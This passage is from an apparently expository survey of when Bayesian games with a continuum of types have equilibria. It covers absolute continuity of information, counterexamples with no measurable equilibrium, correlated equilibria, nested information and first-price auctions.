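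Compactness must be proved without using the geometry of types. Suppose first that countably many events are enough to describe what a player may know, as they are when the type is a real number. Choose countably many events that approximate all the others, and countably many continuous functions of the action that approximate all other such functions. Given a sequence of strategies, record the average of each chosen function over each chosen event. This gives countably many bounded sequences, so a diagonal argument finds one subsequence of strategies along which all the averages converge. The limits determine a behavioural strategy, and the subsequence converges weakly to it.

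Balder also needs the players' strategies to converge jointly under the product of the marginals when each converges separately. The 1988 paper includes a new result on the weak convergence of such products. The Cournot formula for $U_1$ illustrates the idea. When types are independent, the average of a product of one-player functions is the product of their averages. Sums of these products can approximate more complicated functions, because finite unions of rectangles can approximate events in a product space. Expected payoffs are then continuous and linear in each player's own strategy, and a fixed-point theorem completes the proof.

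When countably many events cannot describe the type sets, Balder's 2002 proof reduces the game to a simpler one. Any measurable function depends on only countably many events, and so does any countable collection of such functions. The payoffs and the density therefore depend on only countably many of the events that the players might observe. One can discard the rest and find an equilibrium of the simpler game. It is also an equilibrium of the original game, because the discarded information affects neither payoffs nor the density-weighted odds of the other players' types, so no player can gain by using it.

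According to Greinecker and colleagues, Balder generalised every substantial assumption except absolutely continuous information.

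## Players who observe the same number: when absolute continuity fails

The simplest failure of absolute continuity occurs when two players see the same number, drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. The prior then puts all its probability on the diagonal $t_1 = t_2$, which has probability zero under independent draws, because $2^m$ squares of side $2^{-m}$ cover it and their total area, $2^{-m}$, shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. The prior therefore has no density with respect to independent draws, and the Milgrom–Weber proof needs that density to move the correlation into the payoffs.

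Now let each player choose $-1$ or $1$, and let both receive the product $a_1a_2$, which is 1 if their actions match and $-1$ if they differ. Suppose both follow $s_n$, the strategy that alternates between $1$ and $-1$ on $2^n$ equal intervals of types. Because they see the same number, their actions always match, and they earn 1 for every $n$. But each player's strategy converges weakly to a fair coin toss. Two independent coin tosses match half the time, so players who follow the limiting strategies earn 0 on average.

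The payoff jumps only because both strategies change together. If player 2 keeps playing $s_m$ while player 1 plays $s_n$ with increasing $n$, their actions match for exactly half of the types once $n$ exceeds $m$. The payoff is then 0, the same as if player 1 tossed a coin against $s_m$.

So the existence proof fails at the step where expected payoffs must be continuous in all strategies at once. The game still has many equilibria. Both players can always choose 1, or follow any other common plan, and earn the highest possible payoff. The two coin tosses also form an equilibrium, because both actions earn 0 against a fair coin. Some games that violate absolute continuity have no equilibrium, but they require a more intricate information structure.

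### Tests for absolute continuity

As the previous section showed, jointly normal types satisfy absolute continuity for any correlation strictly between $-1$ and $1$. They violate it when the correlation is $-1$ or $1$, because each type is then an exact linear function of the other and the prior lies on a line. Even a tiny amount of random variation in one type given the other is enough here for absolute continuity to hold.

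For example, suppose player 1 sees a uniform number $t$, and player 2 sees $t$ plus an error drawn uniformly from $[0, 1/1024]$, with values above 1 starting again from 0. The prior has density 1024 on a thin band and 0 elsewhere, so it satisfies absolute continuity. If both players follow $s_n$ in the matching game, their expected payoff is $1 - 2^n/1024$ for $n \le 10$ and 0 for larger $n$. At $n=1$ they earn 0.998, almost as much as with a shared number. At $n=10$ the intervals are as short as the range of the error, and the players match only half the time. Fabbri and Moroni (2024) use noise of this kind in dynamic games, where they extend absolute continuity to players whose private information includes some individual error.

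The noise has to replace the shared number. If both players see $w$ exactly and each also has private information $t_i'$, their types are $(w,t_1')$ and $(w,t_2')$, and the prior still fails absolute continuity. Kojevnikov and Song explain that a player who sees $w$ is certain that the other player saw the same value, so a product distribution that covered every such belief would have to give positive probability to each of uncountably many values, which is impossible. The same problem can arise when principals react to the same reports from an agent.

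A prior also fails absolute continuity if one player's type is an exact function of another's, $t_2 = g(t_1)$, and $t_2$ has a continuous distribution. An independent draw of $t_2$ would then equal $g(t_1)$ with probability zero. But the prior satisfies the condition if $g$ takes only countably many values. For instance, if player 2 sees only the first two decimal digits of player 1's number, the density is 100 where the digits agree and 0 elsewhere. The condition also doesn't restrict how the parts of a single player's type are related, as He and colleagues point out. A bidder can know both the area of a field and its exact value per acre, even if one is a function of the other.

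With three or more players, absolute continuity can fail even when every pair of types is independent. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and let $t_3$ be the fractional part of $t_1+t_2$. Any two of these types are independent, but together they determine the third, so the prior lies on a surface that has probability zero when all three types are drawn independently. Expected payoffs can then jump in the limit, even though no two players have any information in common. Suppose each player chooses a number in $[-1,1]$, everyone receives the product of the three, and type $t_i$ chooses $\cos(2\pi n t_i)$. The expected product is $1/4$ for every $n \ge 1$, but in the limit the players randomise independently with mean zero, which gives an expected product of 0.

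Mutual information offers another test. It measures how much one type reveals about the other. For a prior $p$ with density $f$ with respect to the product of its marginals, it equals

$$I = \int \ln f(t)\, p(dt),$$

and it is infinite by definition if no such density exists. A prior with finite mutual information therefore passes, and with more than two players the same integral gives the same test. For jointly normal types, $I = -\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2)$, which is about 3.1 at $r = 0.999$ and infinite at $r=\pm1$. If two players share exactly the first $m$ decimal digits of their numbers, $I = m\ln 10$, which grows without limit as they share more digits.

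Absolute continuity can hold even when mutual information is infinite. Suppose both players see the same whole number $k \ge 2$, drawn with probability proportional to $1/(k(\ln k)^2)$. The mutual information is infinite, but the prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the product of its marginals because there are only countably many types.

How restrictive the condition is depends on whether the model includes information that players share. According to He and colleagues, the condition is widely satisfied in economic applications. Stinchcombe (2011), in *Correlated equilibrium existence for infinite games with type-dependent strategies*, argues that one might expect competing firms to share many continuous components of their information, such as input prices and technological knowledge. Both can be right, because economists often write down a joint density for private costs and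 treat public information as fixed. If the model includes the public information, the condition usually fails. Stinchcombe reports that when two or more players can infer the same continuously distributed number, expected payoffs are not jointly continuous for generic payoff functions (all but exceptional ones).

### Correlation that survives in the limit

In the matching game, the limiting coin tosses at least form an equilibrium. Milgrom and Weber's Example 2 shows that the correlation between players' actions can remain in the limit even when the strategies that produced it do not. Stinchcombe gives such an example, credited to Milgrom and Weber and to Cotter, in which two players again see the same uniform number and each chooses $L$ or $R$. Each receives 10 if both choose $L$, 2 if both choose $R$, and 0 otherwise.

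Suppose both players choose $L$ and $R$ on alternate intervals of length $2^{-n}$. This is an equilibrium for every $n$, because at each number a player does best to match the other. Each player's expected payoff is $(10+2)/2 = 6$. As $n$ grows, the two strategies, taken separately, converge to independent fair coin tosses, which give each player an expected payoff of $(10+2)/4 = 3$. The limit of these equilibria is therefore not an equilibrium, because a player who always chose $L$ against a fair coin would earn 5.

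The joint distribution of numbers and actions has a different limit, in which the players both choose $L$ with probability $1/2$ and both choose $R$ with probability $1/2$ whatever number they see, as if they were watching the same coin. Expected payoffs stay at 6. No pair of behavioural strategies gives this distribution, because the players randomise independently once they have seen the number. To match with probability 1, they would have to choose $(L,L)$ for certain or $(R,R)$ for certain at almost every number, instead of each with probability $1/2$.

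Greinecker and colleagues relate the example to what Myerson and Reny call strategic entanglement, in which players coordinate on tiny variations in something they all observe, and the coordination persists in the limit even though the variations vanish.

### When limits of equilibria are equilibria

*Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* also has a theorem on how the set of equilibria varies with the parameters of the game. Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2008) explain in *Uniform Continuity of the Value of Zero-Sum Games with Differential Information* that Milgrom and Weber let the common prior vary and used absolute continuity to ensure that limits of equilibria are themselves equilibria.

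The reason is easiest to see when the marginals stay fixed and the priors have densities $f^k$ that approach a density $f$. If payoffs never exceed $B$ in absolute value, then for every strategy profile $\sigma$,

$$|U_i^k(\sigma) - U_i(\sigma)| \le B\int |f^k(t)-f(t)|\,\hat p(dt).$$

Here $U_i^k$ is the expected payoff under the $k$-th prior and $\hat p$ is the product of the marginals. If the integral tends to zero, expected payoffs converge uniformly over all strategies. The limiting payoff $U_i$ is continuous, so if no player can gain by deviating in any game in the sequence, no player can gain by deviating in the limit.

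When priors converge only weakly, a limit of equilibria need not be an equilibrium. In the $L$–$R$ game, suppose the players' numbers agree in their first $k$ binary digits and have independent digits after that. The prior has density $2^k$ on $2^k$ small squares along the diagonal, so it satisfies absolute continuity for every $k$. Choosing $L$ when the $k$-th digit is 0 and $R$ when it is 1 is an equilibrium, since both players see the same $k$-th digit. As $k$ grows, the priors converge weakly to the shared-number prior, and the strategies converge to the two coin tosses, which are not an equilibrium.

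In that example the limiting prior violates absolute continuity, but a limit of equilibria can fail to be an equilibrium even when the limiting prior satisfies the condition. Suppose the players' numbers always share the $k$-th binary digit and all other digits are independent. The density $f^k$ is 2 where the $k$-th digits agree and 0 where they differ. As $k$ grows, the priors converge weakly to independent uniform types, which satisfy absolute continuity. The same strategies are an equilibrium for every $k$, but they again converge to coin tosses, which are not an equilibrium in the limit. The inequality above does not help, because the integral of $|f^k-1|$ equals 1 for every $k$.

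An economist who solves a game on finer and finer grids of types therefore has to show separately that the limit of the solutions solves the original game.

Two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, can have equilibria even when absolute continuity fails. Einy and colleagues note that expected payoffs need only be continuous in each player's strategy separately for Sion's minimax theorem to give both players optimal strategies. They also show that the value of the game, the expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee, changes continuously with the players' information, and that limits of optimal strategies remain optimal. These results require payoffs to be well behaved in actions but do not restrict information. Games with a concave potential also have equilibria without any condition on information.

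### Conditioning on public information

For other games, one remedy is to treat the shared number as fixed, find an equilibrium for each of its values, and then combine these equilibria.

Suppose the two Cournot firms both see the price of steel, $w$, drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, and that a unit costs firm $i$ an amount $w + c_i$. The private costs $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent of each other and of $w$, and uniform on $[0,1]$. The firms' types are $(w,c_1)$ and $(w,c_2)$, which violate absolute continuity. But once $w$ is known, only the private costs remain uncertain, and they are independent. Repeating the calculation from the previous section with the demand intercept $4-w$ gives

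$$q(w,c_i) = \frac{17}{12} - \frac{w}{3} - \frac{c_i}{2}.$$

This is an equilibrium for each $w$, and because it is continuous in $w$ and $c_i$, it is also an equilibrium of the whole game.

In general, once everyone knows $w$, the players face a game $G(w)$. If the private parts of the types satisfy absolute continuity conditional on almost every $w$, and payoffs are continuous in actions, then almost every $G(w)$ has an equilibrium. A deviation in the whole game changes a player's payoff by the average of the changes in the games $G(w)$. If the players follow an equilibrium in almost every $G(w)$, almost none of those changes is a gain, so the combined strategies form an equilibrium of the whole game, provided they are measurable.

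The proviso matters when some of the games have several equilibria. In the $L$–$R$ game, both $(L,L)$ and $(R,R)$ are equilibria at every number. Choosing $(L,L)$ on a non-measurable set of numbers and $(R,R)$ elsewhere would not give a strategy, and the expected payoff would be undefined. The equilibria of $G(w)$ form a nonempty compact set because expected payoffs are continuous. If the type sets are complete separable metric spaces, this set also varies measurably with $w$, so one can choose an equilibrium for each $w$ measurably, by a measurable selection theorem such as that of Kuratowski and Ryll-Nardzewski.

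Kojevnikov and Song report a more general 2024 result by Levy. Levy divides the possible states into components such that everyone always knows which component they are in, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If almost every component has an equilibrium, so does the whole game, subject to regularity conditions on how the components fit together.

Such conditions are needed because the components may not have usable labels. Hellman and Levy (2017) study this problem in *Bayesian games with a continuum of states* for purely atomic types, whose beliefs put all their probability on countably many states. They prove that an equilibrium exists if the common knowledge relation is smooth, meaning that some measurable function gives each component its own number. In the steel example, $w$ is that number. They also show that for every relation that is not smooth, some beliefs and payoffs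 produce a game with no equilibrium.

Conditioning also doesn't help when types determine one another without any public component. In the three-player example above, where $t_3$ is the fractional part of $t_1+t_2$, the players observe no common number to condition on.

### Allowing the players to correlate

Another remedy is to weaken the solution concept. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a device draws recommendations at random and gives each player only their own. No player can gain by departing from their recommendation. In the $L$–$R$ game, the device could toss one coin and recommend either "always $L$" or "always $R$" to both players. This produces the limiting distribution that independent strategies could not, with expected payoffs of 6.

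Cotter adapted the idea to Bayesian games in 1991. The device recommends complete plans, each giving an action, or a randomisation over actions, for every type. It draws the plans independently of the players' types, since a recommendation could otherwise reveal one player's private information to another.

Cotter tried to prove that such an equilibrium always exists when action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous in actions. The argument starts with a sequence of simplified games in which players can distinguish only finitely many sets of their own types, and these sets become finer along the sequence. Each game has an equilibrium. Cotter then takes a limit of these equilibria in the space of finitely additive probabilities, which obey the usual addition rule for finitely many events but not always for infinitely many. This space is compact in a topology that makes expected payoffs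 continuous, so a limit exists and keeps the correlation.

Such a limit is hard to interpret as a random device. In the $L$–$R$ game with alternating plans, it assigns probability one, for every $n$, to the set of plans from the $n$-th onward, even though no plan belongs to all of these sets. Cotter's second step therefore replaces the limit with a nearby ordinary, countably additive probability.

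Stinchcombe uses the same alternating plans to show that this second step fails. In the $n$-th simplified game, let the device always recommend the $n$-th pair of plans. As $n$ grows, both plans converge weakly to a fair coin toss. Under the only ordinary probability near the limit, the device therefore always recommends the pair of independent coin tosses. But a device that always recommends the same pair of plans gives a correlated equilibrium only if those plans are already an equilibrium without it. The coin tosses are not an equilibrium, because a player earns 3 from them but would earn 5 by always choosing $L$ against the other player's coin toss.

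The counterexample does not refute Cotter's conclusion, which Stinchcombe proves with a different argument. A correlated equilibrium exists for any information structure if payoffs are integrable, measurable in types and continuous in actions, and the action sets are compact.

The proof uses nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitely small and infinitely large numbers to the ordinary ones. Stinchcombe divides each type set into infinitely fine pieces that can still be treated as finite in number. The resulting game has an equilibrium. The piece containing a player's type then acts as an extra signal. In the $L$–$R$ game, the players would choose $L$ on even-numbered pieces and $R$ on odd-numbered ones, so the correlation no longer disappears. The hard part is showing that the extra signal gives players no new information about one another's types. Stinchcombe then replaces the signal with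 an ordinary random number, drawn independently of the types, that gives the same distribution of types and actions.

The players need access to such a device for this equilibrium to describe what they do. Carbonell-Nicolau raises the further concern that a player may want to lie about their type if the device relies on players to report their types. Suppose player 1 earns 2 for matching player 2's action and 1 otherwise, while player 2 always earns 1. Player 1 has one of two equally likely types, neither of which affects payoffs, and player 2 chooses $A$ or $B$ according to a fair coin. The device recommends player 2's action to player 1's first type and always recommends $A$ to the second type. The second type learns nothing about the coin and can't get an expected payoff above $3/2$, so this is a correlated equilibrium in Stinchcombe's sense. But if a mediator relied on player 1's report,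 the second type would claim to be the first and earn 2.

In a communication equilibrium, players report their types to a mediator who recommends actions, and no player gains by lying or disobeying. Carbonell-Nicolau proves that, for compact type and action sets and a suitable notion of convergence, limits of equilibria in finite approximations are communication equilibria. These limits need not be correlated equilibria in Stinchcombe's sense. When Carbonell-Nicolau published the result in 2021, it was still unknown whether every game with compact type and action sets and payoffs continuous in actions has a communication equilibrium.

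## Two-action games with no equilibrium

In the last section, players who saw the same number could always settle on a common plan, so their games had equilibria even though the Milgrom–Weber proof no longer worked. For many years after 1985, nobody knew whether a game without absolute continuity could lack an equilibrium. It can, even if each player has only two actions. With finitely many actions, every payoff function is continuous in actions, so the information structure must be what rules out an equilibrium.

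"Equilibrium" here still means an equilibrium in measurable strategies, because expected payoffs would otherwise be undefined. A further reason, which Hellman (2012) gives in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, is that nobody can explicitly construct a non-measurable strategy.

### Simon's game of reflected sequences

Simon gave the first example in 2003, in *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria*. A fair coin toss for each integer position determines a doubly infinite sequence $y = (\dots, y_{-1}, y_0, y_1, \dots)$ of the letters $a$ and $b$. Player 1 cannot tell $y$ from its mirror image about position 0, in which the letters at $i$ and $-i$ are swapped. Players 2 and 3 cannot tell $y$ from its mirror image about the midpoint of positions 0 and 1, in which the letters at $i$ and $1-i$ are swapped. Each player considers the two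 possible sequences equally likely.

Applying one reflection and then the other shifts the sequence by one place. Each player considers only two sequences possible, but a player who reasons about what the others think, and about what they think the others think, eventually has to consider every shift of $y$.

The payoffs are a variant of matching pennies. Player 1 wants to differ from players 2 and 3, who want to match player 1. Player 2 has a bias towards action $L$, and player 3 towards $R$. The letter $y_0$ affects only player 1's payoff, and only when player 2 plays $L$ and player 3 plays $R$. Player 1 then earns 1 from $L$ and 0 from $R$ if the letter is $a$, and the reverse if it is $b$.

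Simon proves that this game has many equilibria, assuming the axiom of choice, but that none is measurable. *Locally Finite Knowledge Structures* attributes the result to the shift being ergodic, meaning that any measurable set of sequences unchanged by the shift has probability 0 or 1. A two-player game shows a similar obstacle more simply.

### A chain of best replies

Hellman found the two-player game, and Friedenberg and Meier (2015) modified its payoffs in their *Online Appendix*. In their version, the payoff state $\theta$ is 1 or $-1$, and each player chooses $L$ or $M$. Kojevnikov and Song reproduce these payoffs with the labels of the two states exchanged. The game is symmetric, so one table gives either player's payoffs in both states.

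| Own action | Opponent's action | Own payoff in state $1$ | Own payoff in state $-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ | $L$ | 3 | 4 |
| $L$ | $M$ | 2 | 6 |
| $M$ | $L$ | 2 | 7 |
| $M$ | $M$ | 3 | 4 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the opponent chooses $L$. In state 1, $L$ earns $2+p$ and $M$ earns $3-p$, so a player wants to match the opponent's action and prefers $L$ when $p > 1/2$. In state $-1$, $L$ earns $6-2p$ and $M$ earns $4+3p$, so a player wants to differ from the opponent and prefers $L$ when $p < 2/5$.

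A player's type is an infinite sequence $x = (x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$ of 1s and $-1$s. Type $x$ is certain that the state is $x_0$ and that the opponent's type is the rest of the sequence, $Sx = (x_1, x_2, \dots)$.

No common prior produces these beliefs, except one that puts all its weight on the two constant sequences. Type $x$ of player 1 expects player 2 to have type $Sx$, but that type expects player 1 to have type $S^2x$. The game also violates absolute continuity of beliefs, Kojevnikov and Song's version of the information condition for players without a common prior. Hellman's original game, described below, does have a common prior.

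Set $F_i(x) = 1$ if type $x$ of player $i$ chooses $L$, and $F_i(x) = -1$ if it chooses $M$. If the opponent's type $Sx$ does not randomise, the best reply of type $x$ is to copy its action when $x_0 = 1$ and do the opposite when $x_0 = -1$. Hence

$$F_1(x) = x_0\,F_2(Sx), \qquad F_2(x) = x_0\,F_1(Sx),$$

and applying these equations $k$ times gives

$$F_1(x) = x_0\,x_1 \cdots x_{k-1}\,F_j(S^k x),$$

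where $j$ is 1 if $k$ is even and 2 if $k$ is odd. Take $x = (1,-1,-1,1,\dots)$. Player 1's type $x$ copies player 2's type $(-1,-1,1,\dots)$. That type does the opposite of player 1's type $(-1,1,\dots)$, which does the opposite of player 2's type $(1,\dots)$. The chain has no last type whose action could settle the others.

Some types do have to randomise. Player 1's type $(1,-1,1,-1,\dots)$ wants to match the action of player 2's type $(-1,1,-1,1,\dots)$, which wants to choose a different action. These two types play matching pennies, and in equilibrium they choose $L$ with probabilities $2/5$ and $1/2$.

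Such types are rare, however. For any type $y$ of the opponent, exactly two of a player's types expect to face it, $(1,y)$ and $(-1,y)$. If $y$ does not randomise, neither does. If $y$ randomises, both face the same $p$, but their cut-offs differ, so at most one is indifferent. Suppose that fair coin tosses determine the signs in $x$. The share of player 1's types that randomise is then at most half the share of player 2's types that do, and the same holds with the players exchanged. Both shares are therefore zero.

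Fair coin tosses do not describe any player's beliefs in this version. They serve only to test whether a strategy is measurable.

### Why no measurable strategy follows the chain

The formula for $F_1$ implies that changing a single sign in $x$ reverses the type's action, no matter how far along the sequence that sign is. A measurable strategy cannot be this sensitive to distant signs. For any measurable function $F$ of the coin tosses, there is a $k$ and a rule $G$ that depends only on the first $k$ signs and agrees with $F$ with probability at least 0.99.

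Reversing the next sign, $x_k$, reverses $F$ but leaves $G$ unchanged, so $G$ agrees with $F$ at exactly one of the two sequences. The two sequences are equally likely, so $G$ agrees with $F$ with probability exactly $1/2$. This contradicts the choice of $G$, so $F$ is not measurable.

Friedenberg and Meier use a different argument, which goes back to an example by Levy. Exchanging the signs at two positions changes either no signs or two, so it leaves the action unchanged. By the Hewitt–Savage theorem, a measurable set of coin-toss sequences that all such exchanges leave unchanged has probability 0 or 1. But reversing the first sign swaps the types that choose $L$ with those that choose $M$, so each set would need probability $1/2$.

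### Approximate equilibria can fail too

An economist might be satisfied with strategies from which no type can gain more than, say, $1/100$. Even this is impossible here.

For any type $y$ of the opponent, at least one of the two types that expect to face it, $(1,y)$ and $(-1,y)$, prefers one action by at least $1/7$. The worst case is $p = 3/7$, where each type's advantage is exactly $1/7$. If that type can gain at most $1/100$ by changing its strategy, it chooses its worse action with probability at most $7/100$. We call a type decided if it chooses one action with probability at least 0.93, so at most one of $(1,y)$ and $(-1,y)$ is then undecided.

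If $y$ is decided, both types prefer the action that the chain prescribes by at least 0.86. Each therefore chooses its worse action with probability below 0.012, so both are decided. By the halving argument above, undecided types have total probability zero. The actions that decided types favour must follow the same formula as before, so they cannot be a measurable function of the type.

Hellman proves that the original game has no approximate Bayesian equilibrium for any tolerance below $1/100$. This remains true after small changes to the payoffs or the players' beliefs. By contrast, Simon told Hellman that Simon's game has approximate equilibria for every positive tolerance.

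### Optimal for every type, or optimal on average

In Hellman's original game, chance draws a whole number $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$ and, independently, a sequence $x$ of fair coin tosses. One player is active when $n$ is odd and the other when $n$ is even. Only the active player can earn anything.

The player active at $(n,x)$ cannot distinguish this state from $(n-1,(1,x))$ and $(n-1,(-1,x))$, where the other player is active. (If $n=1$, there are no such states.) All three are equally likely, because $n-1$ is twice as probable as $n$ but each of the earlier states also requires a particular extra sign. The player active at $(n,x)$ earns nothing at the earlier states, so only the opponent's behaviour at $(n,x)$ matters. The opponent's type there is the one active at $(n+1, Sx)$, so each type has to reply to the next type along the chain, as in Friedenberg and Meier's version.

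The actions are $U$ and $D$. When $x_0 = 1$, $U$ earns 1 against $U$ and 0 against $D$, while $D$ always earns 0.3. When $x_0 = -1$, $U$ always earns 0.7, while $D$ earns 1 against $U$ and 0 against $D$. A player again wants to match the other's action if $x_0 = 1$ and differ from it if $x_0 = -1$, but the cut-offs for the probability that the other plays $U$ are now 0.3 and 0.7. Hellman's proof multiplies these payoffs by three to offset the two states in which the player earns nothing. The prior violates absolute continuity because, given one player's type, at most three of the other's continuum of types are possible.

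With a common prior, we can also consider how much a player could gain on average by changing strategy before learning their type. Suppose every type active at $n > 10$ chooses $U$. Let the types active at $n = 10$ play best replies to this, then those at $n = 9$, and so on down to $n = 1$. Each action depends on at most ten signs, so the strategies are measurable, and every type active at $n \le 10$ plays optimally.

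Later types with $x_0 = -1$ could each gain 0.3 by switching to $D$, but the player who is active at odd $n$ has such a type with probability only $1/1024$, and the other player with half that probability. Neither player can therefore gain more than 0.0003 on average, and a later cut-off makes the possible average gain as small as one likes. The game has approximate equilibria in the weaker sense that averages gains over types, which Jacobovic and Solan call Harsanyi $\varepsilon$-equilibria, but not in the type-by-type sense.

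Hellman left open whether a game could lack approximate equilibria even on average. Simon and Tomkowicz constructed such a game with three players in *A Bayesian game without ϵ-equilibria* (2018), and Jacobovic and Solan report that the same pair later found one with two players. The table shows which kinds of measurable equilibrium exist in each game when the tolerance is positive but small.

| Game | Players | Exact | Approximate for almost every type | Approximate on average |
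|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hellman | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Simon and Tomkowicz | 3 | No | No | No |

The distinction disappears for exact equilibria under a common prior, except for types with total probability zero. In games like the 2003 example, Simon shows how to correct the strategies of those types as well. The method collects the types that could gain by deviating, then the types that consider them possible, and so on. The whole collection still has probability zero, so if the game restricted to it has an equilibrium, the players can switch to that equilibrium there without affecting anyone else.

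### An equilibrium on every component

Such restricted games do have equilibria. A component of Hellman's game consists of a starting state, every state that some player considers possible there, every state that some player considers possible at those, and so on. It is countable because each step adds only finitely many states.

Finding an equilibrium on one component is easy. Once one type's action is fixed, the rule "match if $x_0 = 1$, differ if $x_0 = -1$" determines all the others. No contradiction arises, because $n$ increases by one at each step along the chain, so the chain never returns to an earlier type.

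Simon proves a more general result for games with countably many states and finitely many actions. It requires that only finitely many players are involved at each state and that each player's payoffs are bounded. To prove it, Simon lists the states and solves the game restricted to the first $k$ of them. As $k$ grows, some subsequence of these solutions converges for every player, and the limit is an equilibrium. The proof does not need a common prior.

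Combining the components requires choosing an equilibrium on each of uncountably many components. Each component has at least two, because reversing every action in an equilibrium gives another. The axiom of choice allows this selection. The combined strategies are optimal for every type, since no type considers more than three states possible, but they are never measurable.

Adding a player can remove even equilibria in non-measurable strategies. Hellman and Levy suggest adding a player whose payoff is an integral over the other players' actions. If those actions are not measurable, the new player's expected payoff is undefined. The published version of *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* (2014) includes a game with no equilibrium even in non-measurable strategies. Kojevnikov and Song write that Friedenberg and Meier obtain a game with no equilibrium by using the universal type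 space, which contains every coherent hierarchy of beliefs.

### Components that can be labelled

Hellman and Levy distinguished games by whether the common-knowledge relation is smooth, meaning that a measurable function can give each component its own number. No such function exists for Hellman's game. Changing finitely many signs in $x$ leaves the state in the same component, so the function's value would not depend on any finite set of signs. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, the function would then be constant with probability one for each $n$. A single component would therefore contain almost all sequences, but each component is countable and has probability zero.

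The working paper expresses the same condition in terms of public knowledge. The relation is smooth if the component can be identified from countably many events, each of which is common knowledge whenever it occurs. For example, if everyone sees the price of steel, its binary digits provide such events. In Hellman's game the players share no information of this kind, even though each can rule out all but three states.

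Hellman and Levy show that smoothness of the relation also rules out a paradox about priors that occurs in Hellman's game. The game has a common prior over all its states but none on any infinite component. The players always consider the states they cannot distinguish equally likely, so a common prior on a component would have to give every state the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1.

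A weaker condition is enough for approximate equilibria on average. Hellman and Levy (2022) prove in *Equilibria Existence in Bayesian Games* that they exist if the relation is hyperfinite, meaning that it is the union of an increasing sequence of measurable relations with finite classes. For the strategies with a cut-off at $n=10$, for example, ignoring the links beyond that level breaks the earlier part of each component into finite pieces and affects few types. Simon and Tomkowicz's game uses a non-amenable action, and non-amenability, roughly, prevents one from cutting components into finite pieces while affecting so few types.

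### Players ranked by how much they know

Another positive result concerns games with nested information, in which player 1 knows everything player 2 knows, player 2 knows everything player 3 knows, and so on. Formally, each player's type determines the next player's type: $t_{i+1} = \kappa_i(t_i)$ with probability one, for some measurable function $\kappa_i$. For example, a firm's managers, large investors and small investors might have nested information about its finances. In Hellman's game, neither player's type determines the other's.

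Nested information often violates absolute continuity, for instance when two players see the same number and a third sees nothing. Fixing the public information does not help here, because the third player does not know the number. A smooth labelling does not help either, because all the states belong to one component.

In 2024, Jacobovic and Solan proved that approximate equilibria exist when information is nested. If action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous in actions and bounded by an integrable function, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ there are strategies from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ on average by deviating. If the sets of actions and possible payoffs are finite, there are also strategies from which almost no type can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

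The proof works because reasoning about other players' beliefs now ends after finitely many steps. With two players, player 1 knows player 2's type, so player 1's belief about that type adds no information. One can therefore round player 1's beliefs about the payoffs to finitely many values, then round player 2's beliefs about both the payoffs and player 1's rounded beliefs. The resulting game has finitely many types, so it has an equilibrium, which is an approximate equilibrium of the original game if the rounding is fine enough.

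Jacobovic and Solan's 2025 version, written with Levy, proves that an exact equilibrium exists, with almost every type playing optimally. The theorem assumes finite action sets, bounded measurable payoffs and types in complete separable metric spaces. It also extends to compact action sets, players with different priors and tree-like information structures.

Taking a limit of approximate equilibria would not work, because of the correlation described in the previous section. Suppose players 1 and 2 see the same uniform number and each earns 1 if their actions match. Player 3 sees nothing, and earns 1 from $L$ if the other two match and 2 from $R$ if they differ. If players 1 and 2 switch together between $L$ and $R$ on ever shorter intervals of the number while player 3 chooses $L$, each of these strategy profiles is an equilibrium. In the weak limit, players 1 and 2 each choose $L$ or $R$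 with equal probability, independently of each other. Player 3 then earns $1/2$ from $L$ but 1 from $R$, so the limit is not an equilibrium.

The new proof instead treats each number separately. At almost every number, the two actions always match, and the pair keeps returning to both $(L,L)$ and $(R,R)$. One can therefore choose $(L,L)$ for numbers below $1/2$ and $(R,R)$ for the rest. Player 3 still earns 1 from $L$ and has no reason to switch.

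The general proof starts with the least informed player. It takes a limit of that player's strategy and of the expected payoff from each action, then constructs limiting behaviour for the better-informed players that gives the same expected payoffs on average. With more players, such choices are needed for a continuum of types at once, and a theorem of Jean-François Mertens ensures that they can be made measurably. Existence had been an open question even for general three-player games with the information structure in this example.

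The theorem covers games in which everyone acts once. Its proof also works for games with several stages if, at each stage, the least informed player learns what the most informed player knew one stage earlier. Jacobovic, Levy and Solan conjecture that nested information without such disclosure is not enough to guarantee an equilibrium. They also leave open whether an equilibrium always exists in stopping games, where each player decides in every round whether to end the game, when the horizon is finite and information is nested. Another open question is whether the hierarchies of beliefs that arise under nested information have a canonical description.

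## First-price auctions: when payoffs jump

The games in the last section have no equilibrium because of their information structure. In a sealed-bid auction, the information can be as simple as one likes, but the payoffs jump. Take a first-price auction, in which the higher of two bidders wins a painting and pays their own bid. The bidders' values $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, a bid can be any number in $[0,1]$, and the auctioneer settles ties by tossing a fair coin. Bidder 1's payoff is

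$$u_1(b,v) = \begin{cases} v_1 - b_1 & \text{if } b_1 > b_2,\\ \tfrac12 (v_1-b_1) & \text{if } b_1 = b_2,\\ 0 & \text{if } b_1 < b_2.\end{cases}$$

Independent values satisfy absolute continuity, but payoffs in a first-price auction are discontinuous in the bids. Suppose bidder 1 has value 0.8 and bidder 2 bids 0.30. Bidder 1 earns nothing by bidding 0.29, 0.25 on average by bidding 0.30, and 0.49 by bidding 0.31. Payoffs jump in this way whenever the bids tie at anything other than the bidder's value. Such ties are possible for every pair of values, so excluding a few exceptional types doesn't restore continuity, and neither the Milgrom–Weber theorem nor Balder's version applies.

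The auction still has an equilibrium, in which both bidders bid half their value. If bidder 2 does this, a bid of $b \le 1/2$ by bidder 1 wins with probability $2b$ and earns $2b(v_1-b)$ on average, which is largest at $b = v_1/2$. Bids above $1/2$ cost more than a bid of $1/2$ and win no more often. Without continuity, an equilibrium may or may not exist. When values are correlated or have different distributions, there is often no simple formula to guess, so proving existence requires a theorem that allows for jumps.

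### Payoffs that a player can secure

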